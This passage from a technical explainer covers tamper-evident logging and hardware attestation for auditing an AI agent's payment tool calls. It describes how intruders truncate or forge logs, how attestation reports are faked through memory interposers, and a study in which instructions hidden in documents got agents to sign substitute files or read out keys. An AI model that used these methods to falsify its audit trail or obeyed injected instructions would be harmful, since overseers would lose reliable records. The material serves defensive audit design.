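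The gateway holds every user's HMAC key, so its administrator could also forge a message in which a manager requests the payment and give it a valid HMAC. Kodathala accepts that the log can't prove authenticity to an outsider who distrusts the operator, and suggests giving each user a private signing key instead. The administrator could still delete a manager's message but would have to steal that manager's key to forge one.

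The operator can also erase old message contents and tool arguments from the log, for example to comply with a privacy request. The chain still verifies afterwards because it covers hashes of the content, not the encrypted originals. The system logs each round of erasure, so an auditor can see that it happened but can no longer read the details of the affected calls.

Who administers the second machine therefore matters as much as the separation. If one person at the invoice firm has root on both machines, an intruder on the agent's machine still can't steal the key, but that person can rewrite everything. The firm could have its auditor or a hosting company run the signer, or ask the payment gateway to sign its own receipts, as Figuera proposes. If the firm runs the signer itself, it should at least give the two machines different administrators, and it still needs outside checkpoints.

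## Protecting old entries after the kernel is compromised

An intruder may take control of the kernel on the machine that holds the signing key. Schneier and Kelsey's log changes its key after every record and destroys the old one, so the intruder can't alter earlier records without detection. Cryptographers call this property *forward integrity*.

Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, credit the idea to Bellare and Yee, who formalized it for audit logs in 1997.

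### A new key for each record

The recorder and the auditor start with the same secret key, K_1. The recorder uses K_1 to make a MAC, or tag, for the first record. It then computes the next key and overwrites the old one, and does the same after every record:

K_(i+1) = F(K_i)

F is a one-way function, so computing K_2 from K_1 is easy but computing K_1 from K_2 is infeasible. According to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019), a common choice for F is a pseudorandom function. Its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the key.

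Suppose an intruder takes over the kernel after call 3 of the invoice run. By then the recorder has completed these steps:

```
tag_1 = MAC(K_1, record_1)     K_2 = F(K_1)     erase K_1
tag_2 = MAC(K_2, record_2)     K_3 = F(K_2)     erase K_2
tag_3 = MAC(K_3, record_3)     K_4 = F(K_3)     erase K_3
```

The intruder finds K_4 in memory and can compute K_5 and every later key, but not K_1, K_2 or K_3. The auditor kept a copy of K_1, so she can compute all the keys and check every tag.

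| What the intruder tries | Does the auditor notice? |
|---|---|
| Invent a record for call 4 | No, because the intruder has K_4 |
| Change the amount in record 3 | Yes, because the new tag would need K_3 |
| Swap records 1 and 2 | Yes, because each position has its own key |
| Delete record 2 and move record 3 up | Yes, because she checks the second record with K_2 |
| Delete record 3 and continue the log | Yes, because the next record would need K_3 |
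| Delete record 3 and end the log there | No, because records 1 and 2 still have valid tags |

The last row describes *truncation*. An intruder who wants to hide the payment can end the log just before it.

### Detecting a missing end

To detect truncation, the recorder can keep a running tag that covers the whole log. It includes the previous tag in each new one and keeps only the latest:

T_i = MAC(K_i, record_i ‖ T_(i−1))

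After call 3, the intruder finds T_3 and K_4. To pass off records 1 and 2 as the full log, the intruder would need T_2, which the recorder has overwritten and nobody can recompute without the erased keys. The auditor must also require a final tag, since a log without one could have been cut off at any point.

With a single running tag, she can tell that something has changed, but not which record. The recorder could store every intermediate tag to help her find the change, but then the intruder could delete every record after record 2 and present the stored T_2 as the final tag.

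### Altering a record before it has a tag

A tag can't protect a record from changes made before the recorder computes the tag. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary system logging takes 25 to 250 milliseconds to move a record out of the kernel's queue. Many earlier secure logs computed tags only after this move. An intruder who gains root before then can alter or delete the waiting records, and the recorder then tags the altered records and any others that remain. This is a *race condition*, because the outcome depends on whether the intruder or the recorder is faster.

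Records from just before the takeover are most at risk, and they may be the only evidence of how the intruder got in. Mishra and Sekar examined 15 recent, publicly available attacks that give an ordinary user root access. The three fastest shut down the logger within 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds of starting. Under heavy load, Linux's standard audit system took one to ten seconds to write a record to disk.

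The kernel therefore has to tag each record synchronously, while handling the system call and before the record joins the queue. A proxy in user space has the same weakness if it queues records before signing them.

Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings, which tags records synchronously. It adds about 340 nanoseconds to the kernel's work on each call. All the processor's cores share one sequence of keys, so only one core can tag a record at a time. In a test that repeatedly read a single byte, the slowdown grew from about 20% to 48% as more threads ran in parallel.

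### Three kernel loggers compared

Two later systems tried to reduce this overhead. In *Faster Yet Safer*, Hoang, Wu and Yuan built their tags from AES, a standard cipher, with a fixed, publicly known key. Their improved version, QuickLog2, combines all the tags into one. Nitro, the eBPF logger from *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, also combines tags, but periodically saves encrypted copies of the running tag.

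| | KennyLoggings | QuickLog2 | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | One stored with each record, unencrypted | One for the whole batch | One running tag per core, and occasional encrypted copies |
| Secrets in memory | About 3.2 MB of keys computed in advance | The current key and state | About 1.2 KB on a 36-core machine |
| What the auditor learns if a record has changed | Which record fails | Only that the batch fails | Which saved copy was the last to match |
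| Slowdown | About 10% in light tests, 500% to 3,000% in heavy ones | About 10% in light tests, 500% to 3,000% in heavy ones | About 6%, according to Mishra and Sekar |

The heavy-load figures for the first two systems come from Mishra and Sekar, who ran both on up to eight cores. They reproduced the original papers' figures of around 10% only when they used the same light workloads. QuickLog2's developers, for instance, had tested a database with a single client that produced about 4,000 events a second. Either system would probably slow busy servers unacceptably. Each also runs on only one old version of the Linux kernel.

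### How Nitro updates its tag

Nitro keeps a secret state S_i as well as a key K_i. It uses a second pseudorandom function, G, to tag the record, and combines the result with the running tag by XOR, written ⊕. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Applying it twice with the same value restores the original. For each record, Nitro computes:

```
T_i     = T_(i−1) ⊕ G(K_i, record_i)     update the running tag
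W_i     = F(S_i, 2)                      make a mask, if saving a copy
E_i     = T_i ⊕ W_i                      encrypt the copy
K_(i+1) = F(S_i, 1)                      replace the key
S_(i+1) = F(S_i, 0)                      replace the state
```

After call 3, the running tag is:

T_3 = G(K_1, record_1) ⊕ G(K_2, record_2) ⊕ G(K_3, record_3)

To remove record 3 without detection, the intruder would have to cancel the last term, which requires the erased key K_3. The intruder might find the saved copy E_2 on disk, but can't turn it into T_2 without the mask W_2. That mask came from S_2, which Nitro has also overwritten.

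### The forward-authenticity game

Cryptographers often define security as a game between an attacker and an honest system. The developers of Nitro use a game for *forward authenticity*, their term for the protection of records from before a takeover. It has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses q records, M_1 to M_q.
2. The honest system picks a random initial key and state, then tags the records in order. It also encrypts a copy of the running tag after each one.
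3. The attacker receives the final tag, all the encrypted copies, and the current key and state.
4. The attacker submits a log of any length and a final tag.

The attacker wins if the auditor accepts the tag for a submitted log that doesn't begin with the original q records in order. Adding records after the original ones doesn't count as a win, because anyone with the current key can do that.

The game is deliberately easier for the attacker than a real intrusion, in which the intruder doesn't choose all the records and Nitro saves far fewer encrypted copies. KennyLoggings fails the test because the attacker can win every time by submitting a shorter log with the stored tag that matches it.

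For Nitro's method, *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* proves that the attacker's chance of winning is at most

(chance of breaking F) + (chance of breaking G) + 1/2^64

where "breaking" a function means telling its outputs from random values. The last term is the chance of guessing a 64-bit tag. The proof covers a single sequence of keys. A machine with 36 cores has 36 sequences, so the bound is 36 times as large. The guessing term is then about 1 in 5 × 10^17, which is still negligible. The other terms rest on the unproven but reasonable assumption that Chaskey, the lightweight MAC that Nitro uses for both functions, has no serious weakness.

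### Recovering the unchanged records

When the final tag fails, the auditor can use the encrypted copies to find how much of the log she can still trust. She recomputes each copy from the records she received and looks for the last one that matches. Every record up to that point that dates from before the takeover is unchanged. If Nitro saved a copy after call 2 and the intruder changed record 3, the auditor could still rely on records 1 and 2.

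The developers tested this on two recorded attacks, 20 times each, saving a copy after every record. Nitro detected the tampering and identified the unchanged records every time. With fewer copies, the auditor would have to discard some genuine records along with the altered ones.

Nitro can't stop an intruder from deleting the copies or the whole log, so its developers suggest combining it with storage that nobody can rewrite.

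### Separate keys for each core

Nitro gives each processor core its own key, state and running tag, so cores don't have to wait for one another. A key and state together take 32 bytes, or 1,152 bytes for 36 cores.

In a test that simulated a mail server with 16 threads, the separate tags accounted for about 80% of the variation in running time between four versions of the system. Most of the rest came from moving records out of the kernel less often. Nitro's records in that test averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard audit system, so there was less data to tag.

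The separate tags protect the order of records on each core but not between cores, as Mishra and Sekar point out. If the harness opened the invoice on one core and contacted the payment gateway on another, the auditor would have to rely on timestamps to tell which came first. In stress tests, Nitro's developers merged the records by timestamp and core number and found no ordering errors, but this method assumes that the cores' clocks agree.

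### Speed and lost records

The developers report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing loggers in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in tests based on ordinary software such as web browsers and databases. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

They also measured how many records each system lost under heavy load. The table shows three of their seven stress tests. eAudit is a fast logger without tags, and the third column shows its results after the developers added Nitro's cryptography to it.

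| Test | QuickLog2 | eAudit with Nitro's tags | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Repeated reading and writing | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0% | 0% |

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* reports losses of 31% to 98% in competing systems, but all of those figures are for QuickLog2. The developers didn't run KennyLoggings, but assumed it would perform worse because QuickLog2 had outperformed it in earlier tests.

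Even Nitro's small losses could be a problem because, according to Mishra and Sekar, it cannot tolerate dropped records. If the kernel adds a record to the running tag and then loses it, as could happen under heavy load, the auditor's recomputed tag won't match, and the log will look as if someone tampered with it. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 have the same weakness, because a dropped record makes the auditor lose track of which key belongs to which record.

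WinSeal gives each record a sequence number and uses that number to select the key, so losing one record doesn't affect the checks on the others. An attacker without root could still overload the machine to make it drop records, so the firm has to decide how seriously to treat a gap in the records.

WinSeal also sends records to a remote server, normally within 5 milliseconds. Nitro keeps its records in memory and transfers them to user space once a second. This delay gives an intruder more time to destroy evidence, although Nitro's developers correctly argue that it doesn't weaken detection, because a root user could alter the records on disk anyway. WinSeal slowed programs by about 15% on average, which may be worthwhile if the auditor needs the records themselves and not just proof that someone removed them.

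When a process repeats a system call with the same arguments within a second, a variant called Nitro-R keeps only the first record and discards the repeat before tagging it. This removed about 88% of records in the stress tests and 50% in the others. Nitro-R would be a poor fit for the invoice agent, since an auditor may need to know whether the agent contacted the gateway once or twice. The developers recommend ordinary Nitro for financial systems.

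### If someone reads the key early

Nitro's guarantee assumes that no attacker learns the kernel's secrets before gaining root. An attacker might infer them from clues such as how long a computation takes (a *side-channel attack*) or read them through a bug that exposes kernel memory.

Suppose an attacker reads K_2 and S_2 just before call 2, then gains root after call 3. The attacker can compute K_3 from S_2, cancel the terms for records 2 and 3 from the running tag, and add terms for false ones. The auditor would accept a log in which call 3 paid a different account. Only record 1 would be safe, because its key was already gone.

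Nitro keeps only 16 bytes of state per core, which gives an attacker less to find than KennyLoggings' 3.2 MB of keys. But anyone who obtains a core's state can forge every later record on that core. WinSeal limits the damage by starting from a new random value after every 65,536 records, so a stolen key eventually becomes useless.

### If an erased key survives

Forward integrity also fails if an intruder can recover old keys. With K_1 and the initial state, the intruder could recompute every later key and rewrite the whole log.

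Erasing a key reliably is hard. Mishra and Sekar explain that a compiler may remove the instruction that erases a key, because the program never uses the erased value again. Linux may also move a page of memory without clearing the old copy, and a program may leave part of a key on its stack, an area of memory for temporary values. Mishra and Sekar erase keys with a function that compilers must not remove, and keep the keys in memory that Linux never writes to disk. They consider the remaining risks small but don't eliminate them.

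Virtual machines add another risk. If the firm's hosting company saves a snapshot of the machine's memory soon after logging begins, the snapshot contains the early keys. Someone who obtained the snapshot months later could rewrite the log from the time it was taken, even if the recorder had erased its own copies of the keys.

### If the wrong person has the first secret

In Nitro's design, the auditor chooses the initial key and state, places them in the machine's memory, and keeps a copy to check the log. If she loses the copy, nobody can verify the tags. Anyone who steals it can forge the entire log.

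The firm's administrator is well placed to copy this secret as it arrives. Mishra and Sekar assume that no hostile root user is present when logging begins or in the few seconds after, so their design doesn't cover a dishonest administrator. Forward integrity therefore protects the firm against a later intruder much better than it protects the auditor against the firm, and the auditor still needs outside checkpoints.

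The auditor could also forge the log, because she has the same secret as the recorder. Avizheh and colleagues mention an older system, LogCrypt, that can avoid this problem by using public-key cryptography.

### Passing off a deletion as a crash

A power failure can destroy records that the machine hasn't yet written to disk, or interrupt an update and leave the latest key or tag unusable. In a *crash attack*, an intruder deletes the records they want to hide and then crashes the machine, so that the damage looks accidental. According to Avizheh and colleagues, Blass and Noubir introduced this attack in 2017 and showed that all existing secure logs were vulnerable.

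The auditor has to allow for some damage after any crash, which Avizheh and colleagues estimate from the largest number of records that an ordinary crash could destroy. If that number is 100 and the last surviving record is number 5,000, any of records 4,901 to 5,000 may be damaged, and another 100 may be missing from the end. An intruder could hide a deletion anywhere in that range. The invoice run has only four records, so an intruder could hide the deletion of the whole run there.

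A crash would also undermine Nitro's defence against truncation. Nitro keeps its running tags in memory, so a crash would leave the auditor with only the encrypted copies of them on disk. An intruder could cut the log back to the point where an old copy was saved, delete the later copies and crash the machine. The old copy would match the shortened log, and the auditor couldn't tell how many records had followed it. Nitro's published security analysis covers truncation, side channels and the reuse of old records, but not crashes.

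Blass and Noubir's own defence, SLiC, encrypts the records and stores them in a shuffled order. An intruder who sees the log only once can't tell which records are the newest. But an intruder who sees the log after every new record can compare the versions and work out what changed. SLiC also makes the log slow to search, because the auditor has to decrypt it and restore the order first.

Avizheh and colleagues consider this more patient attacker, who might be an employee, and show that no log can withstand such an attacker if its only protection is a secret known to the verifier. The attacker could copy the machine's entire state after call 2, let the payment go through, restore the copy and cause a crash. The restored machine would look exactly like one that had crashed before the payment.

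They therefore assume a small area of protected memory that the attacker can't read until the takeover. It holds two keys, one that changes with every record and another that changes at random intervals. If the attacker rewinds the log past a change in the second key, that key no longer fits the shortened log. A crash could explain a missing key only if the machine was updating the key when it crashed. This scheme makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the attacker may need to delete only records made since the second key last changed.

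The two-key method leaves the records readable and ran much faster than SLiC's published speed. The firm could also send the fingerprint of each large payment to its auditor immediately. A later crash could still destroy the record of call 3, but the auditor would have evidence that the record had existed.

### SealFS and its long stored key

*SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) describes a tamper-evident log, based on storage, that takes its keys from a long random string instead of computing each key from the last. The firm generates this string, called a keystream, before logging starts and gives a copy to the auditor. SealFS uses a new piece of the keystream to authenticate each addition to the log, then destroys that piece. If an intruder takes over the kernel after call 3, the pieces for the first three records are gone, so the intruder can't forge new tags for them.

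Abela and colleagues considered two attackers and adapted SealFS for the stronger one, who controls the kernel. They generate the keystream in a hardware security module and store the auditor's copy on a separate machine or in other safe storage. The original SealFS doesn't need special hardware or a network of other machines.

The pieces of the keystream are random and independent, so someone who learns one piece can't compute the next, whereas in KennyLoggings or Nitro a stolen secret can reveal all the later keys. But the unused pieces have to stay on the machine, where an intruder with root can read them. Destroying the used pieces may also be difficult on a solid-state drive, which often writes new data to a different place and leaves the old data behind for a while.

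The keystream also runs out. If each record used 32 bytes, one gigabyte would cover about 31 million records. That would last the invoice agent for centuries at four records per invoice, but a server that logged 250,000 system calls a second would use it up in about two minutes. *SealFSv2* (Guardiola-Múzquiz and Soriano-Salvador, 2022) combines the stored keystream with *ratcheting*, which means computing each key from the one before. One stored piece can then supply several keys, but an intruder who steals one of them can compute the later keys derived from that piece.

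The second paper recommends this kind of local protection for autonomous machines with poor connections, such as a robot that is often out of contact. The invoice server needs a working connection to reach the payment gateway, so it could rely more on outside checkpoints.

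## Keeping the key in hardware that the kernel cannot read

A firm can keep its signing key in a device that makes signatures but never releases the key, so that even a compromised kernel can't copy it. But requests to the device normally pass through the kernel, so a compromised kernel can submit a false record of call 3 and get a valid signature on it. The table of key placements lists this as misuse without theft.

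The hardware security module in Abela and colleagues' version of SealFS can't show whether the log entries are true either. They point out that an auditor who verifies the log also confirms, indirectly, that the machine is still using the module.

She can learn more from the signature if the device checks the record against something the kernel can't change, or if she can find out which software requested the signature.

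### Checking what the agent asks to sign

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* tests what happens when an AI agent can use a key but not read it. The key stays in a keystore, such as a smart card or a hardware security module. The agent receives only a *handle*, an identifier that stands for the key and is useless outside the session. It sends the handle and a document to the "Agent Kernel", the Python server that decides whether to pass the request to the keystore.

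The server's main check compares the document that the agent submits with a commitment, the SHA-256 hash of the document that the agent should sign. The operator gives the server this hash before the agent reads any outside text. If the submitted document has a different hash, the server refuses the request. The agent has no tool for changing the commitment. If the operator hasn't committed to a document, the server sends the request to a person for approval and refuses it if nobody answers in time.

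The researchers hid malicious instructions in documents and emails that the agents read. They ran 12 scenarios four times on each of three language models, first without the server's checks and then with them.

| Attack | Attempts | Success without the checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Sign another document before starting the task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
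| Read out the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |

In the signing attacks, 18 of the 108 attempts succeeded without the checks, even though the agent could not reach the key. Keeping the key in the keystore prevented its theft, but the commitments were needed to prevent wrong signatures. The success rates aren't estimates for ordinary agents, because the researchers told the models to follow every instruction and left out a fourth model that resisted nearly all the attacks.

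The zeros for the signing attacks follow from the design, since a substitute document has a different hash. The tests without a commitment are more informative. In these, a second language model compared each request with the user's instructions, but it could see only the file's name and not its contents. It blocked all 60 attempts when the attack replaced `contract.txt` with `appendix_b.txt`. When the researchers renamed the substitute `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, it blocked none, and the attacks succeeded about as often as they did without the second model.

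The paper's method therefore relies on human approval when there is no commitment. In the attack tests, the approval requests timed out, so the results don't show whether a busy employee would notice the wrong file.

The paper suggests that a firm could commit to a payee and an amount before its agent reads an invoice. This would protect call 3 if the firm already had both details from a purchase order. Otherwise, someone would have to approve the payment.

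The researchers' threat model excludes a compromised operating-system kernel, which could alter the Python server's checks and then request any signature. The server's own log has no hash chain or signatures, so an intruder could alter that too. The server must also be the only route to the key. If command-line tools on the same machine could use the key, an agent with `run_command` could get signatures without going through the server.

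The researchers ran most of their tests on a software emulator of a security chip. A physical chip took about 341 milliseconds per signature, and when 20 agents used it at once, 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because sessions expired while the agents waited. A chip this slow can't sign a record of every system call, but it could sign the Merkle root of each batch.

### Measuring the software with a TPM

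The chip in that test was a *trusted platform module*, or TPM, which many computers contain. Designers of secure logs have used TPMs to store keys, perform cryptographic operations and give outsiders evidence about a machine's software, according to *EmLog* (2017). An ordinary keystore does not provide that evidence.

A TPM has a set of registers that software can't simply overwrite. To add a measurement, usually the hash of a program, software asks the TPM to perform this update:

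R_new = H(R_old ‖ measurement)

This is a hash chain with its latest link inside the chip. In *measured boot*, each program hashes the next one and updates a register before starting it. A simplified version with one register looks like this:

```
R_0 = all zeros
R_1 = H(R_0 ‖ H(boot loader))    the firmware measures the boot loader
R_2 = H(R_1 ‖ H(kernel))         the boot loader measures the kernel
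```

A modified kernel can't remove its own measurement, because the boot loader added it to the register before the kernel ran. The kernel could update the register again, but finding an update that returned it to an approved value would require breaking the hash function. No earlier program measures the first piece of firmware, so the auditor has to trust it.

She checks the machine as follows:

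1. She sends the machine a new random number.
2. The TPM signs that number and a hash of the chosen registers, using an attestation key that never leaves the chip. The result is called a *quote*.
3. The machine sends her the quote and its list of measurements.
4. She checks the signature and the number, recomputes the registers from the list, and compares each measurement with those of approved software.

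The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old quote. The verifier also needs a certificate that links the attestation key to a genuine TPM.

When a kernel creates a new signing key at each start, a quote can tie that key to the measured kernel. The kernel can add the hash of its new public key to a register before any user-space program runs. A root user might add another key's hash later, but the kernel's hash would come first in the list.

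The firm can also configure the TPM to use a stored key only when the registers have approved values. An administrator who started a modified kernel could not then sign with that key.

### Files loaded, but not calls made

Linux can continue measuring after startup through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The kernel hashes each file that the administrator's policy covers, such as a program, library or kernel module, before using it. It adds the hash to a list and updates a TPM register, so a quote can also cover the list.

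For the invoice run, the list could show that the machine loaded an approved version of the harness, but not whether the harness called `send_payment`, how often, or for what amount. IMA normally lists an unchanged file only once, so the list could be the same whether the machine made one payment or a thousand.

The list might also omit `pay.py`. Linux runs the Python interpreter as a program, but the interpreter reads the script as data, and some policies don't cover files that programs only read. The firm should make sure its policy covers scripts.

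An attacker who exploits a bug in a running program can change its behaviour in memory without loading a new file. If an attacker takes over the kernel this way, the registers keep their approved values and the TPM still signs whatever the kernel requests.

TPMs can provide stronger evidence about files. Millet's *AICert v1.0* describes a tool for fine-tuning, or training an existing AI model further. The tool uses a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip, to certify the hashes of the training code, the data and the resulting model. Millet says that developers could use it to prove they hadn't trained a model on copyrighted data. That seems too strong, because an auditor would need to examine the data and trust the measured software to have recorded every input.

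### Enclaves and Arm's secure world

The firm could instead move the recorder and its key into memory that the kernel can't read. Intel's SGX lets a program put some of its code and data in an *enclave*, a region of memory that the processor prevents the kernel from reading or changing. The kernel still schedules the enclave and handles its files and network traffic, so it could stop the recorder or give it a false invoice.

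Many Arm processors have a similar feature called TrustZone, which separates a *normal world*, where Linux runs, from a *secure world* with its own small operating system. The Linux kernel can't read the secure world's memory. *EmLog* puts a logging system for small devices there. According to the paper, the design withstands the compromise of a key and lets outsiders verify where the logs came from. The system also supports protected connections to peripheral devices, which could help a sensor but not an agent whose payment request goes through Linux.

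### A formal definition of attestation

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *CRYPTFLOW*, give a formal definition of what such hardware has to do. Their system lets several parties run a neural network together without revealing their data to one another. Each party has an idealized device with a private signing key, sk, and a matching public key. The device accepts two commands:

- **Commit:** The party submits a function g. The device returns a token, Sign_sk(H(g)), and refuses to accept a different function later.
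- **Compute:** The party submits an input w_i. The device picks a random value r_i and runs the function on these values and its previous state:

  (y_i, state_i) = g(i, w_i, r_i, state_(i−1))

  It returns the output y_i, the new state and the signature Sign_sk(y_i ‖ i).

Anyone who knows g can use the token to check which function the device runs, and the signature to check that the function produced the output. The counter i shows each output's position.

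This definition requires only the signing key to stay secret. The device's owner may see the inputs, the random values and the state. That suits an audit, because the firm already knows whom it paid and the auditor mainly wants to rule out false records.

For call 3, g could be the recorder, w_3 the details of the payment and y_3 the finished record. The definition guarantees that y_3 is what the recorder produces from w_3, but not that w_3 is true. A recorder that relies on the harness's description could therefore attest an invented payment. A better recorder would open the encrypted connection to the gateway from inside the enclave, send the request itself, and record the reply. The kernel could block the request or the reply but couldn't change either unnoticed.

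In the SGX version, the enclave creates its own signing key, and Intel's attestation service signs a token containing the enclave's code hash and public key. The auditor checks Intel's signature, then the code hash, then the enclave's signature on the record.

Unlike the ideal device, a real enclave may not retain its latest state. It loses its memory when it stops, so the host has to return a saved copy when it restarts. A dishonest host could return an old copy and fork the log. The auditor can detect this by comparing checkpoints.

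Enclaves can also be slow for large programs. Kumar and colleagues ran an image-recognition network in 25.9 seconds without enclaves and 75.4 seconds with them. The SGX version they used had at most 128 MB of protected memory. A recorder needs much less memory than a neural network, so this slowdown is a better reason to keep the model outside the enclave than to avoid enclaves altogether.

### Confidential virtual machines

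A *confidential virtual machine* protects an entire virtual computer, including its operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Both are mainly for customers who rent servers. The cloud provider's control software, called the *hypervisor*, starts the virtual machine but should not be able to read its memory.

This lets the firm move its existing agent into the virtual machine with few changes. But the virtual machine's own kernel, called the *guest kernel*, is then inside the protected boundary. If the harness creates a record-signing key in the virtual machine, an intruder who controls the guest kernel can copy the key, as on an ordinary computer.

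The hardware keeps a separate attestation key outside the virtual machine, where the guest kernel can't read it. The hardware uses this key to sign reports containing a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes attestation as evidence that the protected environment actually ran the code the customer wanted. For a confidential virtual machine, this evidence covers the code present at startup, but not everything that ran afterwards.

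An intruder can exploit that difference because the guest chooses a short value to include in each report, often the hash of a public key. A compromised guest kernel could insert the hash of its own key and still get a genuine report with the original startup measurement. The auditor should therefore record which key the machine presented at startup and question any later replacement.

The table compares these designs when an intruder controls the kernel that the agent uses.

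| Key | Can that kernel read it? | How the intruder could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a TPM | No | Request a signature on a false record |
| Recorder's key in an enclave | No | Give the recorder false inputs |
| Logger's key in Arm's secure world | No | Send the logger false events |
| Recorder's key in a confidential virtual machine | Yes | Copy the key and sign anything |
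| Hardware attestation key for that virtual machine | No | Request a genuine report that names the intruder's key |

### Protecting the records themselves

Hardware can also protect the log from deletion, which signatures and forward integrity can't prevent. A design called HardLog adds a separate audit device to the computer. The kernel sends its records to the device, where a later intruder can't alter them. Before a security-critical event, the computer waits until the device has stored the record of that event and the earlier records. Records of routine events may arrive after a short, limited delay.

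OmniLog, a later design, aims to protect every record as soon as the kernel creates it. This removes the delay during which an intruder could alter unprotected records.

If the firm treated connections to the payment gateway as critical, HardLog could store the record of call 3 before the payment request left the computer. But neither design can ensure that a compromised kernel reports later calls accurately.

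*Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a log for smart devices that lets one device keep a receipt proving what another device logged.

### Attesting graphics processors

The language model behind an agent usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs can sign a report about their firmware and security settings. Software in a confidential virtual machine typically checks this report before sending private data to the GPU. The auditor therefore needs a report on the virtual machine and another on the GPU.

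Even together, these reports don't establish which model produced an answer or which tool calls it requested. The software inside the virtual machine has to record that information, and the auditor has to check which software recorded it.

The two reports may also come from different computers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged Intel's report for a virtual machine and presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no hardware protection.

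### Reading attestation keys from memory traffic

Chuang and colleagues could forge Intel's report because they had stolen a key by observing traffic between the computer's processor and memory. Memory modules are separate from the processor, so the processor encrypts protected data before sending it to them. An attacker can place a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a module and its slot to observe or alter the traffic.

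On the affected processors, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker can write known values, observe the results and build a dictionary. The WireTap attack used such a dictionary to extract an attestation key from an Intel server (Keysight, 2025).

TEE.fail applied this idea to a newer type of memory. The attestation software used ECDSA, a signature scheme that needs a new secret number k for every signature. The researchers matched encrypted memory reads to entries in a table that the signing software had built, and so recovered k in pieces. One value of k is enough to compute the private key d:

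d = (s × k − z) / r, modulo a public number n

Here r and s form the signature, and z is the hash of the signed message. The auditor knows all three, so k is the only missing value. The attack needed only one signature.

Intel certifies a *provisioning certification key* for each processor, and this key certifies the attestation keys that sign reports. WireTap extracted an attestation key. TEE.fail extracted the provisioning certification key, which the researchers used to certify their own attestation keys. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

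| 2025 attack | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | An interposer on older DDR4 memory | The attestation key for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | An interposer costing under €50, also on DDR4 | SGX-protected memory, potentially including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | An interposer costing under $1,000 on newer DDR5 memory, and a modified kernel | Intel's provisioning certification key, and application signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

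Battering RAM both observed and changed the memory traffic. KU Leuven, where some of the attack's developers work, reports that it also affected AMD's SEV technology.

These attacks require physical access, so an intruder on the internet couldn't carry them out alone. However, eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* notes that someone in the supply chain could install the interposer. The requirement also does little to stop an operator that runs its own servers. If the invoice firm wanted to falsify its log, it could open the computer and change its kernel.

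### The manufacturers' replies

Intel and AMD don't promise that their processors will withstand this kind of attack. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fixes for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a processor update can't repair the memory encryption on current chips.

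Intel can still withdraw trust from keys it knows are compromised. After the TEE.fail researchers built an automated service that issued fake attestations with a genuine key, Intel updated its revocation lists. An auditor who uses an old copy of those lists may accept the fakes. Revocation also can't help if nobody has discovered the theft.

For that reason, the auditor needs to know where the computer is and who can touch it. Intel says a platform's owner can use its machines' certificates to identify them during attestation. The auditor could then accept only particular processors in a data centre she trusts. Chuang and colleagues describe several services that are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

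### New attacks in 2026

Physical attacks on DDR5 memory have since become cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that makes the memory discard new data. The processor reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption doesn't check whether the data is current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed.

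The device costs less than $200, and the attack requires brief physical access to the server and software control of it, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's system. Both manufacturers again said that the attack was outside their threat models.

Two other attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines need no physical access, so a dishonest cloud provider or an intruder on its hypervisor could use them. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes how StackWarp can recover an RSA private key from a virtual machine after causing a single faulty signature. AMD released processor updates for most affected server chips in 2025.

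*Fabricked* (2026) describes an attack that misconfigures the connections between an AMD processor's components. AMD's security processor relies on those connections to write its protective settings to memory. A malicious host that interferes with them during startup can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, which also lists AMD's firmware updates. The auditor should check that a report comes from a machine with the fixes for both attacks.

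Another attack leaves the attestation keys untouched. Some services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections, so that a client can check the server's software as it connects. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker could divert the connection so that the client would verify a genuine server but encrypt its data for the attacker's machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

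An auditor who receives the invoice firm's records over such a connection could similarly mistake another machine's log for the firm's. She can reduce this risk by confirming the recorder's public key with the firm in advance.

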